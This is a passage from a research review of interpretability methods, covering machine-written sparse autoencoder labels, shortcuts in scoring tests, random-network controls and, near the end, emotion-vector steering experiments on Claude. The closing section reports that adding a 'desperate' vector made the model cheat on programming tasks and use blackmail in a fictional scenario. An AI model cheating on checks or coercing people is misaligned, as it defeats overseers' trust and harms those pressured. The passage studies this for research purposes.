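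In the main text, Tatsat and Shater use the labels as evidence about what the risk probe detects. They observe that its strongest features emphasise authentication, accounts and credentials, and suggest that the probe picks up cues about the consequences of an action. All five features they list for Gemma 3 27B have labels about passwords or logging in. For gpt-oss-20b, only one of the five does, and the others include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". Even the Gemma labels don't show that the probe detects consequences. A probe that only detected mentions of passwords would also predict risk well, because Tatsat and Shater sorted tools into risk levels by keyword, and the high-risk group includes tools called "modifypassword" and "forgotpassword".

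Tatsat and Shater also removed features to see whether the tool-need probe depended on them. On gpt-oss-20b, removing the top ten changed four of ten decisions, while removing random features had a negligible effect. This shows that the probe uses those features, but not that their labels are right. Simpler probes on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% against 75.3% for tool need on gpt-oss-20b, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse autoencoder because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. How much that helps the auditor depends largely on whether the labels are right.

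Researchers also use machine-written labels to train other models and as evidence for other findings. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write labels for features, starting with Neuronpedia's existing labels as "ground-truth labels". They knew that these were often too broad and corrected for it in later training, but the first stage rewards the model for copying them. Lasy and colleagues' evidence that experts handle several subjects also relies on machine-written descriptions of features.

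### One label, 101 features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

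McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature in bits:

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that have label a. If four features have the labels "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "she" and "he", identifying one of them takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The label supplies 2 − (2/4) × 1 = 1.5 bits on average, because it doesn't distinguish between the two "plural nouns" features. For the 722 real features, identifying one takes 9.50 bits and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

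The collection is heavily weighted towards grammar, and all 15 of its most common labels concern nouns, verbs, subjects or pronouns, so it isn't evidence that the typical feature in a language model shares its label with six others. A random sample of features would probably have more varied labels. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 different places in the two models. If a model carries the same information from layer to layer, the same label may be right for several features, and adding the layer number would tell them apart. McCann accepts that some of the repetition may be harmless for this reason.

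The annotators' notes suggest that features with the same label can differ. For various features labeled "plural nouns", the annotators wrote that the feature fires in algebra, in scientific contexts, or mainly on the objects of prepositions. They noticed these differences but left them out of the labels. Someone who reads that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" to choose a verb can't tell which of these features is meant.

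Detection scores can't reveal the problem, because they test one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts where two features fire, both get a good score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with its neighbours:

1. Find the eight features that fire on the most similar sets of passages.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of passages, one in which only the original feature fires and one in which only the neighbour does.
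3. Give a scorer the original feature's label and count how often it rates the first passage as the better match.

A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" could score higher if algebra distinguishes the two features. With four pairs per neighbour, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels.

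McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often than human ones but didn't measure this. He and colleagues provide some evidence from 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the features' directions with the labels' meanings to see how often dissimilar features had similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for its labels from a Claude model and 3.7% for labels from the researchers' own model. All three sets of labels described the same features, so many of the collisions in the default labels came from the model that wrote them.

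### One sentence in two alphabets

Labels such as "Olympic athletes" name a subject but no language, so readers will expect the feature to respond to that subject in every language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this expectation with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other letter by letter, which changes the script but not the words or their meaning.

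Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions, and native speakers checked the rewording in each language. Gemma 3 27B then read all the versions. For each sentence, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian version, since two texts that differ in language, script and wording have little in common but their meaning. A language model removed features whose Neuronpedia labels described the form of the text instead of its subject. Karne then counted how often the remaining features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

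| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed reworded English sentences 7.3% of the time and Serbian ones about 30% of the time, averaged over the two scripts. Some of this gap arises because the features were selected for having already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which gave those two languages an advantage. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The selection favoured neither Serbian script, so the comparison between them is cleaner. The features missed the two scripts almost equally often at layer 16, but at layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Serbian Cyrillic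 is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training text, which would explain the order of the miss rates.

Karne recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence, so a feature for Olympic athletes that fired on "skier" but was inactive by the full stop would count as a miss. This affects the comparison between the two Serbian versions less than the comparison with English, because the Serbian versions have the same words in the same order.

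Karne suggests that the failures come from the features and not from the labelling model, because labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels only decided which features stayed in the test and don't affect whether a feature fires. Karne also got statistically indistinguishable results without removing any features. The experiment therefore measures how far the features carry over between languages, and shows that their labels don't include this information. One feature called "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in three of the four forms, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The label is right about the subject, and a manual check found that most labels of this kind were accurate for their features' top-activating examples. But someone who used a feature labelled "deception"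 to monitor a model in several languages couldn't tell from the label where the feature stops working.

### A good score without reading the label

All these scores rest on the assumption that the scorer uses the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to score well without it, starting with the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 windows of text in which the feature fires and five in which it doesn't. The firing windows are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the feature usually peaks on the ninth token. The program marks the tokens where the feature is active, which nearly always include the ninth. In the other five windows, it puts marks elsewhere.

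It is therefore possible to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the label or the text. Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838. The stored tests don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code, and their positions in the silent windows depend on which version of the code Neuronpedia used. If those marks fell at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The silent windows also have more marks (3.6 on average against 1.9), and a second rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions, scored 0.969.

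The clue differs between programs. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software no longer centres the windows by default, but it always marks the same position in the silent ones, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. In test sets that Chen built with this software, the labelling model had also seen 10 of each feature's 50 test examples. In the data that OpenAI released with its neuron labels, the five text sequences that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting that the neuron fires throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

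These results don't show that the language models relied on such cues. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the sequences. On the first 50 features, only 16 test items per scorer had a ninth-token mark that pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers usually answered them correctly. Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks. Some conclusions people draw from the scores may also hold. Chen compared 49 features on Neuronpedia's windows and on new windows cut from web text at random places, using a commercial model called Jev as the scorer. The features' rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.732, and the results didn't meet the standard Chen had set beforehand for harm to the rankings.

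The clues make a score hard to interpret on its own. A rule that ignores the label scores higher than 0.84 on fuzzing, so a score of 0.84 isn't by itself evidence that a label is good. To address this, Chen reports each score next to that of the best such rule and repeats the test with shuffled labels, so that each feature gets another feature's label. On the randomly cut windows, Jev's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model much smaller than the one that writes labels for Paulo and colleagues, scored 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels help predict where the features fire, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Shuffling the labels also doesn't test whether a network that has learned nothing would get equally good scores.

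### Bad feature, bad label or bad score

A low score could mean that the label is bad, or that the feature has no pattern for a label to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a program for inspecting features, to help experts tell these cases apart. They used it on all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with labels from three language models, three scores for each label, and 20 passages covering the whole range of activation strengths.

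In the first of three stages, the experts compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate, and only comparing the features showed that the boundary between them made little sense. In the second stage, the experts judged whether each feature's labels matched its passages. In the third, they attributed each mismatch either to a noisy feature, whose passages had no coherent pattern, or to labels that had missed a pattern.

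Three researchers with experience of such features each spent about two hours on this. They gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier learned from their decisions and sorted the rest, with these totals:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label missed a pattern | 801 | 1,430 | 1,410 |
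| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these figures, about half the features have good labels, and most of the failures come from the sparse autoencoder. Only 5% to 9% of the features have a clear pattern that their labels don't describe.

The totals are rough, because nearly all of them come from the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked the results on 233 features that the experts had sorted by hand, using a reference answer produced by Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers. Averaged over the categories, the experts' decisions had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. These features were harder than average, since the program had picked many of them for being ambiguous, and the reference answer is itself a judgement. But noise was the main kind of failure for all three experts, both in their own decisions and in the totals.

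Whether a feature seems noisy also depends on who is judging it. One expert thought that the label "missing" didn't fit feature 10361, and only later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in phrases like "citation omitted". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. An expert who saw only that text might reasonably call the feature noisy, although it has a clear effect on what the model writes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features of this kind may need a separate category.

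The scores were also poor at identifying noisy features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed thresholds, mainly on the scores, the rules recognised only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but they accepted only 55% to 75% of the features that were well explained according to the reference answer, compared with 84% for the rules. A researcher who keeps every feature with a good score will therefore include many whose passages have no pattern a person can see.

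### Cheap first guesses

The best argument for machine-written labels is that they are a cheap way to decide where to look. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study needed about 50 seconds to judge whether a feature's labels were adequate. At that speed, one person would need roughly 230 hours to check the 16,384 features of a single layer. A researcher who searches Neuronpedia for "deception" and finds 30 features can read the passages for all of them in an afternoon and test the few that look promising. A wrong label then wastes a minute of reading, but it does much more harm if it goes straight into a safety monitor or the results of a paper.

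The labels are also getting better. In tests by He and colleagues, a language model wrote texts to fit each label, and the researchers checked whether those texts made the feature fire. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o mini, succeeded 27.8% of the time. Labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 49% of the time, and labels from He and colleagues' own model 54.5%. Most of the improvement came from using a stronger model. In one case, the default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it did not make the feature fire at all. The new label named the programming language Dart and several terms from its libraries, and a text written from it made the feature fire more strongly than any passage Neuronpedia had stored.

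He and colleagues trained their model by rewarding each label according to the strongest activation it led to in any of the texts. This teaches the model to find something that activates the feature, but not to describe everything that does. In the earlier example, "refunds" would earn a high reward and "returning to an earlier state" might earn a lower one. The new labels also tend to be longer and list several terms, so one correct term can produce a strong activation even if the others are irrelevant. He and colleagues' other tests partly address this, but a detection test on weak activations would address it directly.

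Better procedures could fix many of the other faults. Researchers could show the labelling model weak examples as well as strong ones, and passages in several languages, as Karne proposes. The model could compare each feature with its nearest neighbours before naming it, and keep qualifications like "in algebra" in the label. Test designers could cut windows at random places and use the same marking for passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. Chen has shown that random cutting removes the clue from position, and has worked out the marking change but not yet tested it.

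No labelling procedure can find a pattern in a feature that doesn't have one, or make the boundary between "state" and the other "sta" words meaningful. If Kim and colleagues' experts are right about where most failures come from, the larger gains will have to come from better sparse autoencoders, or from descriptions of what features do to the model's output. An auditor could learn from a more careful label that a feature for deception often misses deception in Serbian Cyrillic text, but would still need another way to detect it.

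## What random directions and untrained networks yield

Chen's test with shuffled labels did not show whether a network that had learned nothing would get equally good labels. Researchers can test this with a random control, as Armstrong and Soelberg did for factor analysis with random numbers, and Andreou and Sirivianos did for Community Notes with shuffled ratings. Language models need more careful controls because their input text has structure that remains even when the network is random.

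### Random directions in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for neurons with a clear meaning in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by 768 activations from BERT's last layer and treated each activation as a neuron, so a neuron here is a direction along one axis of a 768-dimensional space. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

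On the Quora questions, neuron 221 scored highest on questions about the meaning of a song. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described someone pulling an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each set suggests a clear label, and a researcher with only one collection would have had little reason to doubt that label.

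To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the ten sentences that scored highest for a neuron, the ten that scored highest for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length.

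| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top-scoring for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, so a single reader's impression is weak evidence. But the annotators agreed on patterns in the top-scoring sets far more often than in the random sets, so they can't have imagined most of those patterns. The top sentences for random directions did have something in common, which shows that a clear pattern among top examples isn't peculiar to neurons. With only 25 sets, the true rate for neurons could be from about 60% to 93%, so neurons may still show such patterns somewhat more or less often than random directions.

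Bolukbasi and colleagues trace these patterns mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. Suppose a network has two activations and places recipes near (5, 1), football reports near (1, 5) and weather forecasts near (−4, −2). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), football reports score about 4.6, recipes 3.8 and forecasts −4, so the top ten texts are all about football. Along (0.8, 0.6), recipes score highest, at about 4.6. One of the three groups scores highest along almost any direction, so a reader will nearly always find a pattern.

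This also explains why neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning. If a collection has no football reports, recipes come first on both directions, and the reader would have to rename the first direction. The four collections lie in separate regions of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Across them, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They list annotator error as a third source of the illusion.

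Some neurons did have a weak meaning that carried over between collections. For 13.4% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 11.3% in the question-answering passages, the word became steadily more frequent as the neuron's activation rose. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, about 1.5% of pairs would rise in both, but 3.0% did. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor guide to such a trend, because they all come from the top of its activation range and often from one small group of similar texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

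All these random directions came from a trained BERT, and training may well have helped to put similar sentences close together. The experiment therefore shows that BERT's own axes are no easier to name than random directions, but it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing. Testing whether it learned anything requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Networks with random weights

Developers usually start training a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, with random weights, and in that state it cannot predict text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such untrained networks. The autoencoders still produced features that seemed interpretable, and automated scores did not separate them from the features of trained networks. An earlier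 version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, while the newer title emphasizes the metrics.

The result makes sense because an untrained network still receives real text. Every "refund" enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random, and the random layers blur this information without erasing it. The word also recurs in the text, often near "receipt" and "shop". Unlike the network, the sparse autoencoder is trained, and it can reconstruct the network's activations with fewer active units by giving such a recurring pattern its own unit. A language model would label this unit "refunds", and the label would predict well where the unit fires.

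That label would describe the unit correctly. The only mistake would be to infer that the network had learned something about refunds. People who read feature labels usually want to know what the network has learned, and they can't find that out from a score that is just as high for an untrained network.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which units fire on an input and how strongly, and its decoder holds the direction each unit adds to the rebuilt activations.

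They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 units each and measured how well these rebuilt the data x:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version. The result is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average. They also compared each true direction with the closest unit.

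When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds reached an explained variance of about 0.67. But BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as recovered if some unit has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as features in real models seem to be, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and explained variance was about 0.71. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

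Units can reconstruct data accurately without matching the true directions, because different sets of directions can add up to the same point. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), units along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) can rebuild the point (2, 3) at strengths 3.54 and 0.71, although neither has a cosine above 0.71 with a true direction. The penalty on activity should discourage such solutions, but evidently it is often too weak to prevent them.

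Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the units' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more, which limits it to about 37 degrees.
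- In the *frozen encoder*, random numbers determine which inputs a unit responds to. The autoencoder learns only the threshold for firing and the directions of the decoder.

They ran the comparison on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. These are the averages of three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
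|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test used the one unit that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how accurately that unit alone could classify new texts. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. An autoencoder for Gemma has 73,728 units, so some will match a given property by luck.

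The editing test uses facts such as "Paris is in France". A program replaces some of the unit strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts, such as the language people speak there, unchanged. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is 0.06 behind on probing. Across all models and layers, the fully trained version was significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't prove that the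 versions are equal, since each uses only three runs per version.

There is another reason some of the ties are not very informative. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the others. Probably none of the autoencoders could edit facts there.

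The most relevant comparison for labels is a fourth test, a form of detection scoring. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 randomly chosen units per version and scored each label on 100 passages, half of which made the unit fire. The fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. But this score depends only on when a unit fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. With the frozen encoder, where the firing is random, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7.

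So the scores did differ when the firing pattern was random, although some random units still got good labels. The 30% is far below the 82% of random directions in which Bolukbasi's annotators saw a pattern. The models and methods differ, but one likely reason is that the annotators only had to find something the top examples shared, while GPT-4o mini had to predict the unit's firing in new passages, including some where it fired weakly.

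The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A unit therefore can't line up exactly with such a direction, but it can still move a long way towards it. Under the 0.8 limit, a unit that starts at right angles to a direction can reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of 0.31. A tie with this baseline shows that units can score well without pointing exactly the right way, which is a weaker conclusion than that random units do just as well.

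Ordinary training may not move the directions very far, though. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, when most directions were still close to their random starting points, and it ended at 0.86. If the directions stay fairly close through the rest of training, the fully trained version is similar enough to the soft-frozen one to be a problem for people who label its features.

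### Guessing from uninformative pictures

Scores from human participants also need a baseline. In earlier studies of image-recognition models, people saw the pictures that activate a feature most and least, then chose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Guessing should give a score of 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the most activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the feature responds to.

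People still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. They could still see the least activating pictures and rule out an answer that resembled them. If those pictures all show corn, for example, the feature is not a corn detector. Ruling out answers this way helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, and it doesn't tell anyone what the feature does detect.

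An earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 seem easier to interpret. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, however. Suppose people understand a share k of the features and always get those right, and otherwise do as well as the baseline b. Their accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

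k = (a − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50 this is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, so the correction leaves the models practically tied. The original three-point lead is therefore no evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but the opposite ranking isn't well supported either.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks, and used them to compare six other models. In one task, people see examples of what activates a feature and click on the place in a new picture where they expect it to fire. If the activation at that place is higher than at a share p of the picture's pixels, and the average activation is higher than at a share m, the score is

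s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

With m = 0.7, a click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75. A click on a place with average activation scores 0.5, but random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 here and would be higher for a feature that fires more evenly across the picture. People probably click on whatever stands out in a picture, so repeating the test with uninformative examples would give a better baseline.

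In the other task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled pictures, with an average of 3.68. Yet of the six models, DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. We would expect people to feel they understood a feature whether they really did or had projected a meaning onto it, so their confidence can't distinguish the two cases.

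### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal was significantly related to the task.

A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 10,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, about ten will pass. Researchers can prevent this by making the test stricter as the number of voxels grows, but many studies at the time did not. The dead salmon was an effective control because any apparent response to the photographs had to be a false positive.

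*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It proposes that researchers treat an interpretation as a statistical hypothesis and test it against explicit alternatives. In the simplest version, the alternative is that a network with the same architecture and random weights would have given an equally good result. The researcher applies the same method to B such networks and computes

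p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If a label scores 0.84 on the trained network and none of 20 random networks reaches that score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them reach it, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is no longer convincing.

The paper reports three such tests with probes trained on a network's activations. The first used BERT and film reviews. At every layer, a probe could tell positive from negative reviews much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a trend towards doing so. A randomised BERT has learned nothing about films, but it gives the word "brilliant" the same starting vector every time, and the probe learns from the labelled examples to associate that vector with positive reviews.

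In the second test, identifying each word's part of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the vectors that enter the network and survives random layers, so the comparison with randomised copies measures what the trained layers add.

In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained model's word vectors and randomized only the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained ones improved it slightly, and the difference was highly significant by the last layers. This comparison isolates the effect of training the later layers. If the word vectors had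 been random too, a better result for the trained model would have shown that it had learned some geography, but not in which part of the network.

Researchers can also shuffle the marks on the examples, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy of the network from early in its training. Many of these controls take little compute because they don't require training another network.

The paper calls this kind of test a low bar, because a result can beat every random network and still have several explanations. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that the output is still correct, and concludes that it depends only on A. Another switches off A and concludes that the output depends only on B. Both explanations fit perfectly, and a random network would rarely do as well. Ruling them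 out requires setting each unit to 1 while the input is 0. Setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which the explanation with only B can't predict, and setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way.

### When a trained feature ties with a random one

When a feature scores no better than a random control, the score is little evidence of whether the feature is meaningful. Suppose that 90% of meaningful features pass a test and 87% of meaningless ones do too. Someone who thought a feature had an even chance of being meaningful should raise that estimate only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.87), or about 51%, after it passes. The tie doesn't show that the feature is meaningless either, because a meaningful feature would probably get a similar score.

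A random version can also tie with the trained one because it carries some meaning itself. Bolukbasi's random directions ran through a space that BERT had organised, and the frozen decoders were paired with encoders that had learned when to fire. In the untrained network, a unit that fires on "refund" can be correctly labelled "refund". Such a tie counts against claims about one particular part, such as "this neuron is special" or "training created this feature", but not against other claims.

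Two sets of features can have the same average score even if one consists of units for single words and the other of units for ideas such as deception, since the labels in each set may predict perfectly. The score doesn't show which set would be more useful to somebody studying the model. To judge that, one would have to compare the labels themselves or check whether they hold for paraphrases and other languages.

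When a study reports that a control scored about the same as the original test, researchers should check the scores. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) used the vectors that enter a language model to predict properties that people associate with words. It reported nearly the same results with shuffled properties, but the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on one set of properties and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another. The shuffled scores are still well above the 0.01 for pure noise, so part of the original score does come from the format of the data. A different control in the same study is more worrying, because the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 when the categories that words belong to were replaced with random ones and the other properties were left unchanged.

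### Replies in defence of sparse autoencoders

Autoencoders could be defended on the grounds that they learn features collectively, so that groups of units stand for something even if single units don't. Korznikov and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people label and steer units one at a time, so this defence would leave those labels without support. They also repeated the probing test with the five best units instead of one. The best frozen version was between 3.0% and 7.9% behind the fully trained one, which they consider a small gap. Five units out of tens of thousands are a limited test of collective meaning, but the reply about labels doesn't depend on that test.

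Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, accept that autoencoders with nearly random directions can score close to fully trained ones on several tests. They still conclude that features have proved useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings. This is a fair reply to the claim that the controls show autoencoders to be worthless, and Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on the method. But tests of usefulness need a control too. If a monitor built on trained features catches 90% of some kind of text and one built on frozen features catches 88%, the first monitor works, but training the directions contributed little to its performance.

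Shi and colleagues also rank claims about a feature by strength, from the claim that it is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the network's computation. A label that predicts where a feature fires supports a claim near the lower end of this ranking, while the strongest claims require intervening on the feature.

A control can also be too strict. In an earlier dispute about a different method, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that looking for meaning by editing a few directions of a network's activations can produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov's definition, so the test can reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's team had seen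 in practice to how the team trained and evaluated, but credited its examples with advancing the field.

The same concern applies to random controls for autoencoders. A tie means little unless the score would have favoured an autoencoder that had found the right features. Researchers could check this on the artificial data, where the TopK version recovered 99.9% of the true directions, by comparing it with frozen versions on a probing test for those directions. If the frozen versions still tied, the probing test would be at fault, and its ties on Gemma and Llama would not be evidence about the features the autoencoders found there.

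## Emotion vectors in Claude: testing a name by intervention

Most of the controls in the last section tested where a feature fires. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also tested what directions do by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. They computed a direction, which they called an emotion vector, for each of 171 emotion words. When they added the "desperate" vector to the model's activations, Claude cheated more often on programming tasks and used blackmail more often in a fictional scenario.

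Someone who says that Claude has a "desperate" vector could mean any of four things, and the researchers don't assert all of them:

| Claim | Position of Sofroniew and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The vector tracks text about desperation | They assert it |
| Changing the vector changes what Claude does | They assert it and call it their key finding |
| The vector plays the part in Claude that desperation plays in people | They assert a limited version, which they call "functional emotions", and add that the mechanisms may be quite different |
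| Claude feels desperate | They say that their results do not imply it |

### From a word to a vector

The word came before the vector in every case. Sofroniew and colleagues first wrote the list of 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and then took four steps:

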